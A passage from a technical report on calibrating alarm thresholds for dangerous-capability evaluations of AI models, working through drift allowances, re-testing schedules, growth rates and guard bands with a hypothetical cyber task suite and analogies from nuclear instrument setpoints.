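| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 | | |

For o3, the new software made little difference on the new tasks, while the new tasks raised the estimate in both the old and new software. METR could therefore attribute most of the overall change to the tasks and to luck. It detected the advantage that GPT-4o and o3 had in Vivaria by comparing the results task by task. The confidence intervals for their time horizons overlap heavily because they allow for a completely new choice of tasks as well as differences between runs.

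Next, the developer converts the old scores to the new test. This is easy if the new test only removes tasks. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* records that the new version dropped 8 of the 74 tasks in version 3.0 and revised 20. Suppose the developer of the cyber suite removes 10 tasks that every recent model solves. The newest model's score falls from 78 out of 120 to 68 out of 110, or 61.8%. The limit falls from 84 out of 120, or 70%, to 74 out of 110, or 67.3%. If the developer left the limit at 70%, a model would have to solve 77 of the remaining tasks to reach it, three more than the converted limit requires.

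If the developer replaces tasks with new ones, it needs several reference models of different strengths to convert the limit to the new suite. Suppose three of them score 40%, 55% and 65% on the old suite and 34%, 50% and 61% on the new one. The new tasks are harder, but the gap between the old and new scores shrinks as the models get stronger. Extending a line through the results of the two strongest models converts the old limit of 70% to 66.5% on the new suite. The developer should round this down to 79 tasks, or 65.8%, and allow for error in the conversion, which grows when the limit is above the strongest reference model's score.

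METR's results would be hard to convert this way, since GPT-5's estimate rose by 55% and the stronger Opus 4.5's by only 11%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists the old and new estimates as separate series. For its long-term trend, METR joined the old figures for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 to the new ones for later models. This is reasonable for a trend over six years, but a developer whose newest model is a few points from an alarm threshold needs a more exact comparison. If it can't find a reliable conversion, it should ask its specialists to set a new limit score for the new suite without relying on the old one.

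A better harness requires a different correction. In the running example, the limit score of 70% refers to what a determined user could get from the model. If new tools raise the reference model's score by 2 points, the test is closer to measuring what such a user could get. The developer should therefore keep the limit score at 70% and reduce the allowance for the elicitation shortfall from 8 points to 6, which raises the alarm point by 2 points. Raising the limit score as well would count the improvement twice.

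### Changes that a reference model does not reveal

A reference model shows only the drift that affects that model. Suppose an update to the harness accidentally deletes private reasoning between actions, as the official ARC-AGI-3 harness did by design. The reference is an older model that doesn't use private reasoning, so it still scores 55%. The newest model scores 50% instead of 65%. The developer finds no drift in the reference model's score, and the newest model's lowered score doesn't trigger the alarm.

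Measurements give good reason to expect that the same change in test setup will affect some models' scores more than others. Anthropic's engineers found that more memory helped every Anthropic model they tried, but by different amounts. The UK AI Security Institute found that newer models gain more than older ones from extra tokens. A smaller token budget could therefore lower the newest model's score by several points while barely changing an old reference model's score.

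The reference model for the cyber suite should also solve many of the tasks and fail many, ideally with a score fairly near the limit, so that its score has room to move in both directions. GPT-5.5 scored only 0.4% on ARC-AGI-3, too low to reveal a change that made the test harder. Astra scores between 96.7% and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness, so its score could hardly rise if a change made the test easier.

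A reference model cannot reveal a leak that happened after it was trained. Its weights were frozen before the answers leaked, so its score stays the same while newer models' scores rise. To find the leak, the developer needs tasks that it has kept private and preferably used very little.

The best protection is to run the newest model and one or two older models in both the old and new harnesses before retiring the old one. If their scores shift by different amounts, the developer uses the newest model's shift, because that model is likely to resemble the next one most. This requires keeping the old harness working for a while after replacing it.

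Even this fails when a new model has a feature that no earlier model had. OpenAI found the problem with GPT-5.6 Sol because it scored surprisingly low for a model that had done well at other games. Its researchers then read the records of the model's attempts and turned on the relevant settings. A developer can do the same for every new feature without waiting for a surprising score.

### The drift term for the running example

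In the running example, the developer stores the weights of the previous model and uses that model as the reference. Over several weeks, the developer runs the evaluation on it ten times with the pinned setup, on different days and machines, making 20 attempts at each of the 120 tasks in every run. The ten scores average 55%, with a standard deviation of 1.0 percentage point.

Ten results give only a rough idea of the true spread. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7 to 1.8 points. The developer therefore uses the 95/95 criterion from nuclear setpoints, which requires 95% confidence that the allowance covers at least 95% of results. Only low scores are dangerous, so it uses the one-sided version, for which the multiplier with ten values is about 2.9:

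**drift term = 2.9 × 1.0 ≈ 3 points**

That is a little under four tasks. The two-sided multiplier of about 3.4 would give 3.4 points. With 30 runs and the same standard deviation, the one-sided multiplier would fall to about 2.2. The allowance for task sampling used a multiplier of 1.645 because its standard error came from a formula rather than a handful of measurements.

Part of the 1.0-point spread is chance variation between runs, which the 7.5-point allowance already covers. If the reference model varied as much as the one in Miller's example, chance would contribute a standard deviation of about 0.8 points with 20 attempts per task. Subtracting its variance would leave a standard deviation of 0.6 points for drift and reduce the drift term to less than 2 points. The developer keeps the full 3 points because ten results are too few to support such a fine correction. With a single attempt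 per task, chance would have caused most of the spread, and the developer would have learned very little about drift from the ten runs.

The developer also has to look at the order of the scores. If they had fallen steadily from 56.5% to 53.5% over the ten runs, the standard deviation would still have been about 1.0 point, but something would have been pushing the scores down. The company at the Indian Point 2 reactor mistakenly treated errors of this kind as random. The developer should find the cause and correct it, or add the full decline to the margin.

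In the example, the ten scores show no trend, so the developer treats the 3 points as random error, independent of the errors from task sampling and grading. The 3 points cover small, unexplained variation in an otherwise fixed setup. A new harness could move the score far more, so the developer has to measure that shift separately and correct for it before comparing any score with the alarm point.

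## How often to re-test models and recalibrate the tests

A developer re-tests because its models keep improving, and it recalibrates the test because scores drift even when a model stays the same. The two tasks need separate schedules. A developer that tests a new version every month but never checks the harness may be comparing accurate-looking scores with a limit that no longer fits them. Checking the harness every week keeps the scores accurate, but they will still be out of date if the developer tests new versions only once a year.

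### The growth allowance

Suppose a model scores just below the alarm point. The developer does nothing, and training continues until the next test, which sets off the alarm. The developer then needs time to confirm the result and put safeguards in place, and the model may keep improving while it does so. The margin has to cover all of that growth:

**growth allowance = rate of improvement × (time between tests + time to respond)**

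"The model" here means the developer's most capable version at any given time, including one still in training. A model with fixed weights improves only if someone gives it better tools.

In the running example, the developer tests every two months, needs one month to respond, and expects scores to rise by 2 percentage points a month. The growth allowance is 2 × (2 + 1) = 6 points, or about seven tasks. Other schedules give other allowances at the same rate:

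| Time between tests | Time to respond | Growth allowance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1 month | 6 points |
| 1 month | 1 month | 4 points |
| 1 month | 2 weeks | 3 points |
| 2 months | 6 months | 16 points |
| None (constant testing) | 6 months | 12 points |

Halving both the time between tests and the response time halves the allowance. Testing more often doesn't shorten the response, so a developer whose safeguards take six months to build gains fairly little from it. It would do better to prepare the safeguards in advance, or to stop improving the model once the alarm goes off. If it pauses promptly, only the time before the pause counts as response time, though the allowance must still cover any gains that new tools bring to a model people are already using.

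The calculation also assumes that the developer tests versions still in training. If it tests only finished models, and finishes one every five months, tests are five months apart and the allowance doubles to 12 points.

### Estimating the rate of improvement

The previous model in the example scored 55% and the newest one 65%. If they are five months apart and the harness stayed the same, scores rose by 2 points a month. But the 95% interval for that 10-point gain ran from about 1 to 19 points, so the rate could be from 0.2 to 3.8 points a month. At 3.8 points a month, scores would rise about 11 points in three months.

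A longer record gives a more precise estimate. If a model from 20 months ago scored 25%, the average is still 2 points a month, but the interval narrows to roughly 1.4 to 2.6. But a long record can hide a recent change of pace. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a study by Lyptus Research in which the length of cyber tasks that models could complete doubled every 9.8 months from 2019, but every 5.7 months from 2024.

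In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that it shortened its estimated doubling time for this capability from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted. AISI says it is unclear whether these two models are an isolated break from the trend or the start of a faster one.

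The developer has to convert a doubling time into points before using it in the growth allowance. Suppose the lengths of the 120 tasks are spread evenly over ten doublings, from one minute to about 17 hours of a specialist's time. Each doubling of the task length a model can manage then adds about 12 tasks, or 10 points, as long as the score isn't close to 0% or 100%.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Points a month | Growth over three months |
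|---|---|---|---|
| Lyptus Research, since 2019 | 9.8 months | 1.0 | 3.1 points |
| AISI, November 2025 | 8 months | 1.3 | 3.8 points |
| Lyptus Research, since 2024 | 5.7 months | 1.8 | 5.3 points |
| AISI, February 2026 | 4.7 months | 2.1 | 6.4 points |
| METR's software tasks, as calculated by AISI | 4.2 months | 2.4 | 7.1 points |

A developer that fixed its allowance in November 2025 would have been about 2.6 points, or three tasks, short by February. The running example's figure of 2 points a month matches a doubling time of five months. A real developer in 2026 would have good reason to use a higher figure, given how far the two newest models in AISI's data exceeded the trend.

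AISI fits an exponential curve to the results of the most capable models at each date. Leaving out any one model before Mythos Preview only moves the estimate to between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so no single earlier model determines the result. The evidence is weakest for the hardest tasks. Only six tasks take a specialist eight hours or more, few people have been timed on them, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even with a small token budget. Without that cap, success rates are so high that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon.

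The invented suite would saturate in the same way once a model solved nearly all the tasks, and the measured rate of improvement would fall even if the true rate were rising. The developer should therefore estimate the rate from models that score in the middle of the scale.

When the rate jumps, the developer can turn the formula round to find out how often it now has to test:

**time between tests = growth allowance ÷ rate − time to respond**

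With an allowance of 6 points and a response time of one month, the developer has to test every month if the rate is 3 points a month, and every two weeks if it is 4. At 6 points a month, the response alone uses up the allowance, so the developer has to lower the alarm point, respond faster or slow down the model's development.

### What should trigger a new test

Developers have used calendar time, growth in effective compute, and a noticeable change in capability as triggers. Nine of the twelve company policies that METR surveyed in December 2025 say something about when or how often to test. These are some of their rules, together with the EU's and those in two versions of Google's framework:

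| Rules | When the developer tests |
|---|---|
| Google, 2024 (since replaced) | Aimed at every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (since replaced) | A comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of fine-tuning and similar work |
| Naver | Aims at every three months, or sooner if performance has increased sixfold |
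| Microsoft | A first check at least every six months, and a deeper one for models with frontier capabilities |
| EU Code of Practice | Light tests at trigger points, and a full assessment before release and in certain cases afterwards |
| Google, 2026 | Before a new frontier model's first external release, and again after a material change in capability |

A calendar rule is the easiest for outsiders to check. Under the Code, companies must fully assess their most capable models on the market and send the EU's AI Office an updated report at least every six months. In the running example, a developer that tested only every six months would need a growth allowance of 2 × (6 + 1) = 14 points. California's Senate Bill 53 sets a calendar for reporting. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they specify, large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic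 risk from internal use of their models.

A fixed calendar for re-testing doesn't account for the uneven pace at which models improve. Re-testing after a set increase in compute can leave long gaps between tests, though it once seemed to solve this problem because developers can forecast compute. If a developer's effective compute grew tenfold a year, a sixfold increase would take a little over nine months, long enough to add 19 points at the running example's rate.

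Compute is a particularly poor guide to when to re-test a model during post-training, the work that follows its main training run. A developer can fine-tune a model, reward it for succeeding at difficult tasks, or connect it to better tools, all of which may need far less compute than the main run. For example, instruction training and related work raised the share of METR's tasks that GPT-4 completed from 5% to 30%, but this work would barely count under a re-testing rule based only on raw training compute.

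In principle, *effective* compute could include these gains, since it adjusts for better methods. But the developer would have to test the improved model to find out how much original training compute each improvement was worth, so this measure can't be used to decide when to run that test. Anthropic's version 2.2 dealt with this by using inexpensive automated tests to judge the fourfold increase and by counting fine-tuning in calendar months. According to the policy, Anthropic did not yet have a metric to estimate the effect of such improvements more precisely.

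Post-training also produces new versions of a model under the same name. After reporting on Mythos Preview, AISI received a newer checkpoint, a version saved later in the model's development. It was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated network attacks, succeeding at the previously unsolved one in three of ten attempts. A rule that required tests only when a company announced a new model would not have covered this checkpoint.

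Google DeepMind now bases re-testing on changes in capability. After a post-training run, it compares the new version with the last fully assessed version, using the model's origin, size and scores on general benchmarks. The new version needs another full assessment before external release if it is materially better and Google also believes the improvement could undermine the case for considering the risk acceptable. Google may run light versions of its early warning tests to help it decide.

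Google is right to compare each version with the last fully assessed one. If it compared each version with the previous one instead, ten small improvements could add up to a large one without any of them counting as material. However, general benchmarks may not show a gain in one dangerous skill, and Google doesn't define "material" with a number. Magic, a company that builds coding models, set a numerical threshold in its policy, which calls for a full system of dangerous-capability tests once a model passes 50% on LiveCodeBench, a programming test.

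Changing who can use a model, or how, can matter as much as training it further. OpenAI's policy covers changes such as opening a model to fine-tuning or releasing its weights. Both increase what a determined user could get from the model, even though its score in the old test setup stays the same.

The safest rule is to test at whichever trigger comes first. In the running example, the developer runs the 120 tasks every two months, after every major post-training run, and before any change in access. The growth allowance has to cover two months, the longest possible gap between tests, because the other triggers can only shorten that gap.

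### When tests detect a capability late

The growth allowance assumes that the alarm goes off at the first test after a model passes the alarm point. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, model what happens if tests can miss an ability but never report one that the model lacks. They place all dangers on one scale and assume that each test detects a particular level of danger. The evaluator's estimate is the highest level that any test has detected, so it can be too low but never too high.

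The important quantity is the sensitivity of the tests, *k*, which is how readily they detect danger at a given level. If it is constant, and a model has gone a distance *d* past a threshold, then:

**chance that the tests have detected the crossing = 1 − e^(−kd)**

In the main illustration, the scale runs from 0 to 10, the threshold is at 5, and models become more dangerous by one unit per time step. Sensitive tests (*k* = 2) detect the crossing after 0.5 steps on average. Tests a quarter as sensitive (*k* = 0.5) take about 1.5 steps when they detect it, and have an 8% chance of still missing it when models reach the top of the scale. These numbers are illustrative, and a step is an amount of AI progress with no fixed duration. If a step took five months, the delays would be about 2.5 and 7.5 months.

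Evaluators can also use the formula to place an alarm. To have a 95% chance of going off before a model reaches the limit, the alarm has to be 3/*k* below the limit. That is 1.5 units with the sensitive tests and 6 units with the weak ones. If the limit is at 5, an alarm 6 units lower would be off the bottom of the scale, so no alarm point could give a 95% chance with the weak tests.

Bova and colleagues then suppose that evaluators have few tests for the most dangerous abilities, and cut the sensitivity to 0.1 for everything above level 6. The chance of missing the crossing rises to about 10% for the suite that was sensitive below that level, and to 40% for the other. If the threshold is above level 6, both suites miss the crossing more than 80% of the time.

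The paper recommends starting early and dividing a fixed budget in each period between tests at and above the threshold and tests near the current frontier. With only the first kind, evaluators have little idea of how fast models are approaching the threshold. They may see nothing for years, conclude that the danger is remote, and cut the budget. If they spend everything on tests near the frontier, they choose where to put the next tests based on their last estimate, and if that was too low, the new tests will be too easy and the error will grow. Starting late means building the same tests in less time, with less information about the trend.

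The advice seems sound, and AISI's difficulty with its six longest tasks shows what happens when models outgrow a suite. But the delays are no use for setting a real schedule. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice, that real tests can give false positives, and that the sensitivity of an existing suite is hard to work out. The developer in the running example should not add a detection delay to its 6 points. The allowances for random error and elicitation shortfall already cover scores that are too low, so a second allowance for missed abilities would count the same error twice.

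The developer can write harder tasks now, while its newest model still fails a third of the existing ones. If it waited until a model scored 95%, it would have no working measure of capability growth until the new tasks were built.

### How laboratories and nuclear plants set calibration intervals

Guidance on how often to recalibrate measuring instruments is well developed. ILAC, an international body for laboratory accreditation, and OIML, an international body for legal rules on measurement, published *Guidelines for the determination of calibration intervals of measuring instruments* in 2007. The current edition is *Guidelines for the determination of recalibration intervals of measuring equipment* (2022).

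A laboratory's first calibration interval is an experienced person's estimate of how long an instrument will stay within its maximum permissible error, based on the manufacturer's advice, how heavily the instrument will be used and the conditions around it. NIST (2019) offers a more empirical starting point for cases where its own recommended intervals don't apply. The laboratory plots repeated measurements on a control chart, which has warning limits on either side of the expected value. The first interval is the time that passes before a result falls outside those limits without a correctable cause.

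The 2007 guidelines advise against keeping the first guess without review. They describe several ways to adjust it:

- **Staircase:** the laboratory lengthens the interval if the instrument is within, say, 80% of the permissible error when it comes back, and shortens it if the error is too large.
- **Control chart:** the laboratory plots the results over time, calculates the drift and the scatter, and works out the interval from them.
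- **Time in use:** the laboratory counts hours of operation instead of months, which suits instruments that wear out.
- **"Black box" checks:** users check a few critical readings as often as every day with a simple device, and send the instrument for a full calibration only if it fails.

The staircase is cheap and reacts quickly. But ILAC and OIML warn against stretching the interval too far, because a laboratory that then finds a faulty instrument may have to withdraw many certificates. The black box can miss faults that it doesn't check for.

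Nuclear plant operators have to justify a longer calibration interval before they adopt it. Many wanted to refuel every 24 months instead of every 18, and to calibrate on the same schedule. The NRC's *Generic Letter 91-04* (1991) told them to work out how the extra six months of drift would affect their setpoints, because the original calculations had allowed for drift over the shorter period. If a plant's records showed excessive drift more than rarely, the operator was not supposed to lengthen the interval. The NRC later approved a change from 18 to 24 months for certain checks at the H. B. Robinson plant under this guidance.

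Testing can also be too frequent. A 1992 NRC staff study found that most testing done while reactors were running was important, but that cutting some of it would improve safety, reduce wear on equipment and free staff for other work. Evaluations take money and specialists' time, though they don't wear out equipment as reactor tests do. When a tester reaches a model through another company's servers, each run also exposes private tasks again.

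### A recalibration schedule for the running example

A pressure sensor drifts gradually, so its past behaviour is a fair guide to when it will next need attention. An evaluation can give steady results for a year and then shift by 10 points in an afternoon because an engineer updated the harness. A good record says little about the next update. Most recalibration of evaluations should therefore follow events:

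| Event | What the developer checks |
|---|---|
| A new harness, software library or type of machine | Whether reference models' scores change |
| New, repaired or removed tasks | Whether the limit score needs converting |
| A new grader | Whether the old and new graders agree on saved answers |
| A model with a feature that no earlier model had | Whether the harness lets the model use it |
| Outsiders getting better results from the same model | Whether the elicitation shortfall is too small |
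| Tasks or answers appearing in public | Whether scores on private tasks tell the same story |
| A real attack or trial that the score did not predict | Whether the limit score is too high |

Calendar checks are for changes that nobody noticed or thought worth reporting. At first, the developer runs a full check of its reference model once a month, with 20 attempts at each of the 120 tasks. In the ten runs used to estimate the drift term, this model averaged 55% with a standard deviation of 1.0 point, so about 95% of normal results should fall within 2 points of the average. This range is tighter than the 3 points in the margin because, as in nuclear engineering, a tight tolerance helps to spot a failing instrument.

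Applying the staircase method to that tolerance gives these rules:

| Reference model's score | What happens next |
|---|---|
| 53.4% to 56.6% | The developer may lengthen the interval |
| 53.0% to 53.4%, or 56.6% to 57.0% | The interval stays the same |
| Below 53.0% or above 57.0% | The developer repeats the run, and if the result stands, investigates and shortens the interval |

The repeat run is needed because about one normal result in 20 will fall outside the tolerance by chance. The developer also sets a maximum interval of two months between full checks, so that at least one falls between each regular two-monthly test and the next. Extra tests, such as those after a major post-training run, may still have no full check between them.

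The developer can't lengthen the interval based on good results alone, though. The ten runs covered only several weeks, so they show little about drift over a longer period. Doubling the period raises the 3-point drift term to about 4.2 points if unexplained changes accumulate at random, and to 6 if they are all in the same direction. The developer needs some results from the longer period before it can keep using 3 points.

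At $10 an attempt, the average in AISI's experiments with large token budgets, a full check costs about $24,000. Between full checks, the developer can run a smaller weekly check like the black box, with five attempts at each of 20 tasks, for about $1,000. The standard error of such a small sample can be as high as 5 points, so the weekly check would probably reveal a broken tool that had lowered the model's score by 15 points, but not a shift of 3 points.

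The rest of the calculation also goes out of date, but more slowly. The developer repeats its elicitation experiment for each new generation of models, because newer models have gained more from extra tokens than older ones. Once a year, it asks the specialists whether 70% still corresponds to the hard limit, since attackers' tools and the defences in the threat scenario will have changed.

### What to do with past results after a failed check

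A failed check casts doubt on every result since the last check that passed. If the developer recorded each change to the test, it may be able to find what caused the failure and when, and then only the results after that date are suspect. Otherwise it has to review all of them. More frequent checks leave fewer results to review.

Suppose the reference model passes its check on 1 March. On 15 March, the developer tests a new version of its main model, which scores 58%, and takes no action because the alarm point is 60%. On 1 April, the reference model scores only 51%, 4 points below its average, and a repeat run gives the same result. Adding those 4 points to the main model's score gives 62%, which is above the alarm point.

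The developer should treat the alarm as triggered and start its response at once. The 62% is provisional because the fault may have affected the new model more or less than the reference model, so the developer repairs the harness and reruns the test. By then it has lost more than two weeks of the month it had allowed for a response. At 2 points a month, the model may have gained another point in that time. The margin includes 3 points for drift, but drift and delay together have used about 5.

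If the reference model had scored 59% instead, the test would have been making models look stronger than they are, and any alarm raised since 1 March might have been false. The developer should still continue any response it has begun until a repaired test gives a lower score. Stopping earlier based on an estimated correction would be risky because the correction may be too large.

A corrected score can also call into question the decision to release a model. Under the Code, a company must update its report on a model if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the case for accepting the risk "has been materially undermined". A corrected score above the alarm point wouldn't always meet that standard, but one above the limit score almost certainly would if the company had relied on the model being below it.

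The developer also has to decide whether the failed check belongs in the drift calculation. If it found the cause and made sure it can't recur, it can leave the result out. If it never found the cause, the 51% belongs in the calculation as part of how the test behaves. Adding it to the ten earlier scores raises the standard deviation from 1.0 to about 1.5 points, and the drift term from 3 points to 4.3.

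## Calculating the alarm point

The developer of the invented cyber suite now has five allowances to subtract from its limit score of 70%. Task sampling and run-to-run variation need 7.5 percentage points, grading 2, drift 3, the elicitation shortfall 8, and growth before the next test and response 6. The errors from sampling, grading and drift are random and independent, so the developer combines them by root-sum-square. The shortfall and growth both push in the dangerous direction, so it adds them in full:

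**margin = √(7.5² + 2² + 3²) + 8 + 6 = 8.3 + 14 = 22.3 points**

**alarm point = 70 − 22.3 = 47.7%**

That is 57.2 tasks out of 120, which the developer rounds down to 57. Adding all five terms would give a margin of 26.5 points and an alarm point of 43.5%, or 52 tasks.

The newest model, at 65%, and the previous one, at 55%, should therefore both have set off the alarm. If scores rose steadily by 2 points a month, the developer's models were already passing 57 tasks nearly nine months before the newest test. Even with no allowance for shortfall or growth, the alarm point would be 61.7%, which the newest model exceeds.

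### Which inputs matter most

The table changes one input at a time. All figures except the alarm point are in percentage points.

| Change | Random errors | Shortfall | Growth | Margin | Alarm point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3 | 8 | 6 | 22.3 | 47.7% |
| Drift and grading errors move together | 9.0 | 8 | 6 | 23.0 | 47.0% |
| Tasks share networks (correlation 0.2) | 10.7 | 8 | 6 | 24.7 | 45.3% |
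| 480 tasks instead of 120 | 5.2 | 8 | 6 | 19.2 | 50.8% |
| Half the time between tests and to respond | 8.3 | 8 | 3 | 19.3 | 50.7% |
| The intensive setup becomes the standard one | 8.3 | 3 | 6 | 17.3 | 52.7% |
| Six months to respond instead of one | 8.3 | 8 | 16 | 32.3 | 37.7% |
| 12 tasks | 24.0 | 8 | 6 | 38.0 | 32.0% |

Quadrupling the number of tasks in the suite halves the sampling term but raises the alarm point by only 3.1 percentage points. An unlimited number of tasks would raise it another 1.6 points, to 52.4%. That is the highest alarm point these figures allow, because adding tasks doesn't address weak elicitation or growth.

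The developer would gain almost as much by testing every month and responding in two weeks as by writing 360 new tasks. It would gain more by using the intensive setup in every test, which would leave a shortfall of only 3 points to cover larger token budgets and untried methods. In the table, only a tiny suite lowers the alarm point more than slow safeguards do.

Drift and grading errors could be correlated if, for example, a harness update changed the format of the model's answers and the grader rejected more of them. The developer would then add the two terms first and square the total of 5 points. This makes little difference here because the sampling term is much larger.

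With 12 tasks, each task is worth 8.3 points and the normal approximation behind the sampling term is poor. Rounding 32% down puts the alarm at three tasks, but an exact calculation supports an alarm at four. A model that will reach the limit by the end of the response period may have a success rate of only 56% in today's standard test, which is 70% minus the shortfall and growth. Such a model has about a 3% chance of solving three or fewer of the 12 tasks, so an alarm at four would miss it about 3% of the time, within the 5% that the developer accepts. It has a 10% chance of solving four or fewer, so an alarm at five would miss it too often. Grading errors and drift barely change these figures.

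### Common mistakes in the sum

It is easy to count an error twice when different people supply the terms of the calculation. For example, if the alarm point is already 8 points lower to allow for weak elicitation, and one team also adds 8 points to a score of 40% for the same reason, the corrected score of 48% sets off the alarm with the error counted twice.

Growth and elicitation can also overlap. Suppose 3 of the 10 points that the developer's models gained in five months came from tools that outsiders already had. Those 3 points reduced the developer's elicitation shortfall, and the models themselves improved by only 7 points, or 1.4 a month. The growth allowance should then be 4.2 points instead of 6.

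Another mistake is to treat a guess, such as the 2 points for grading, as a measured 95% bound. The nuclear standard allows an estimate in place of measurements only if it is large enough to bound the error. A best guess doesn't meet that condition, because the true error may well be larger.

A wrong estimate of grading error has little effect on the margin, which would grow by only 0.7 points if the true bound were 4 points. But any error in the estimated shortfall shifts the alarm point by the same amount. The developer allowed 1 point for untried methods, so if those methods were worth 9 points, the alarm point would be 8 points too high. The 95% label can apply at most to the 8.3 points for random error, not to the whole 22.3-point margin.

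Percentage points also become misleading near 0% or 100%. A model that solves 95% of the tasks has few left to solve, so the same gain in capability raises its score less. *a benchmark is a sensor*, a forum post, compares a test to a sensor that works only within a limited range. A test whose tasks are all too hard can't distinguish low capability from very low capability, so a small error in the score may mean a large error in the capability estimate.

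The log-odds scale allows for this by stretching both ends of the range. For a success rate p, it uses:

**log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))**

On this scale, the rise from 55% to 65% is a gain of 0.42 in five months, or 0.25 in three. If that pace is steady, three months of progress adds 5.5 percentage points just below a limit of 70%, but only 1.3 points just below a limit of 95%. A 6-point growth allowance would be reasonable for the 70% limit but far too large for the 95% limit.

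The opposite error, leaving too little room below the limit, is more dangerous. Suppose scores on a very hard suite rise from 3% to 5% in five months and the limit score is 30%. That is 0.4 percentage points a month, so three months of growth seems to need an allowance of 1.2 points. But just below 30%, the same three-month gain in log-odds equals 6.2 points. A developer that extrapolated in percentage points from the low scores would leave about a fifth of the room it needed.

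There is some evidence that log-odds suit real tests better than percentage points. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) compared six AI systems' scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and on its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. The slope relating the scores was 1.312 in percentage points and 0.976 in log-odds, which is close to the 1 that a constant shift between the tests would produce. Six systems are too few to settle the matter, and the tests differ in more than difficulty.

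Sampling error needs separate treatment because it is not constant on the log-odds scale either. The most flexible solution is to simulate thousands of models that will be exactly at the limit when the developer's response ends. For each model, the developer draws a shortfall and a growth rate from their plausible ranges and works back to the model's success rate on today's test. The developer then draws a pass or fail for every task and adds random drift and grading errors. The alarm point is the score that 95% of these models reach or exceed. This method avoids negative alarm points and scores above 100%, but the result still depends on the ranges the developer chose.

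### Comparison with rules of thumb

AI developers have generally used simpler rules, such as a buffer measured in effective compute or months. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes both but doesn't recommend a size for either.

The table applies several rules to the running example. It assumes that effective compute grows tenfold a year, scores rise by 2 points a month, and human experts solve 90% of the tasks.

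| Rule | Alarm point | What the margin covers |
|---|---|---|
| The full calculation | 47.7% | Random error, shortfall and growth |
| A sixfold increase in effective compute | About 51% | About nine months of growth |
| Six months | 58% | Six months of growth |
| Three months | 64% | Three months of growth |
| Halfway to human-expert level | 45% | Not specified |
| The upper end of the confidence interval reaches the limit | 62.5% | Task sampling and run-to-run variation |

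A compute factor helps a developer schedule work on safeguards because compute is easy to forecast, while a number of months is easy to compare with the time those safeguards take to build.

Neither buffer adjusts properly for the accuracy of the test. The calculated margin of 22.3 points equals about 11 months of growth at 2 points a month. If growth slowed to 1 point a month, an 11-month buffer would shrink to 11 points, but the calculated margin would still be 19.3. If growth accelerated to 4 points a month, the same buffer would grow to 44 points, but the calculated margin would be only 28.3. A buffer set in months makes the allowance for test errors depend on the speed of AI progress, even though that speed has no bearing on the test's accuracy.

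*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 paper from the University of California, Berkeley, proposes the halfway rule as an example of how to stay well below human-expert level, especially for models whose weights the developer intends to publish. Users can remove the safeguards from such models, and the developer can't withdraw the models once they are published. Strictly speaking, the rule sets a cautious limit with the margin built in, rather than an alarm below a limit.

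Its advantage is that a developer can use it before anyone has worked out a limit score. But a model that reaches half the score doesn't necessarily have half the ability. If task lengths are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale from one minute to about 17 hours, as in the growth estimates, a model that scores 50% can manage tasks of up to about half an hour. The rule also sets the same alarm point for a suite of 12 tasks as for one of 480.

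The Berkeley paper suggests comparing either the average result or the upper end of its confidence interval with the threshold, and recommends further testing with a larger sample if the interval overlaps the threshold. This method deals well with chance, but on its own it makes no allowance for weak elicitation or growth.

*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends treating results as lower bounds and keeping conservative safety margins. A developer still has to decide how many points the margin should be.

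Rules of thumb are easiest to defend when data are scarce or a mistake would do limited harm. The nuclear standard allows a less rigorous method for setpoints that matter less to safety, though NRC staff have taken no position on what that method should be. A developer could similarly use a fixed number of months for a lower hard limit and save the full calculation for limits on severe harm.

### Guard bands in other fields

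When manufacturers inspect products, they allow for measurement error by applying a stricter limit than the specified one. The gap between the two limits is called a "guard band". *Finite-Sample Decision Instability in Threshold-Based Process Capability Approval* (2026) finds that without one, a manufacturing process whose true quality is exactly at the required minimum passes about half the time, and inspecting more parts does not change that. The paper proposes a margin inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, like the sampling term in the running example.

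Searches of research preprints and the web in October 2026 found no published setpoint or guard-band calculation for a dangerous-capability evaluation, although a forum post may contain one. Researchers have borrowed other ideas from nuclear safety. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes proposals based on nuclear liability law, incident reporting, and "affirmative safety", which requires developers to show that certain risks are below thresholds set in advance. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites a proposal for a "safe operating limit" with five dimensions, including society and ethics, but a developer can't subtract these dimensions from a test score.

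The closest work is *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift* by Platte, Thomanek and colleagues (2026), which treats an AI evaluation as a measurement that needs a stated uncertainty. Their models estimate a person's location in a mine from a smartphone's magnetic field readings. The researchers trained the same kind of model many times and based the decision to deploy it on the 5% quantile, the result that 95% of the trained models exceed.

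The choice of statistic mattered because one configuration easily passed a test based on the average, even though its 5% quantile was less than a tenth of what random guessing would achieve. In another test, run 34 months after training and with a newer phone, the 5% quantile was 16.5 times what random guessing would achieve.

Platte and colleagues look at the low end of a model's results because they want to know whether it is good enough to use. A developer checking whether a model is too dangerous must allow for abilities above the measured score, attackers who get more out of the model than the testers did, and better models before the next test. The same statistics apply, but they account only for the 8.3 points for random error.

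### Is the arithmetic too precise for its inputs?

The main objection to this calculation is that its inputs are too uncertain to support it. Barnett and Thiergart argue that protection has to go beyond the abilities a test has demonstrated, but that "we cannot be certain how far beyond." On this view, the 8 points for the elicitation shortfall are a guess, despite the accompanying table.

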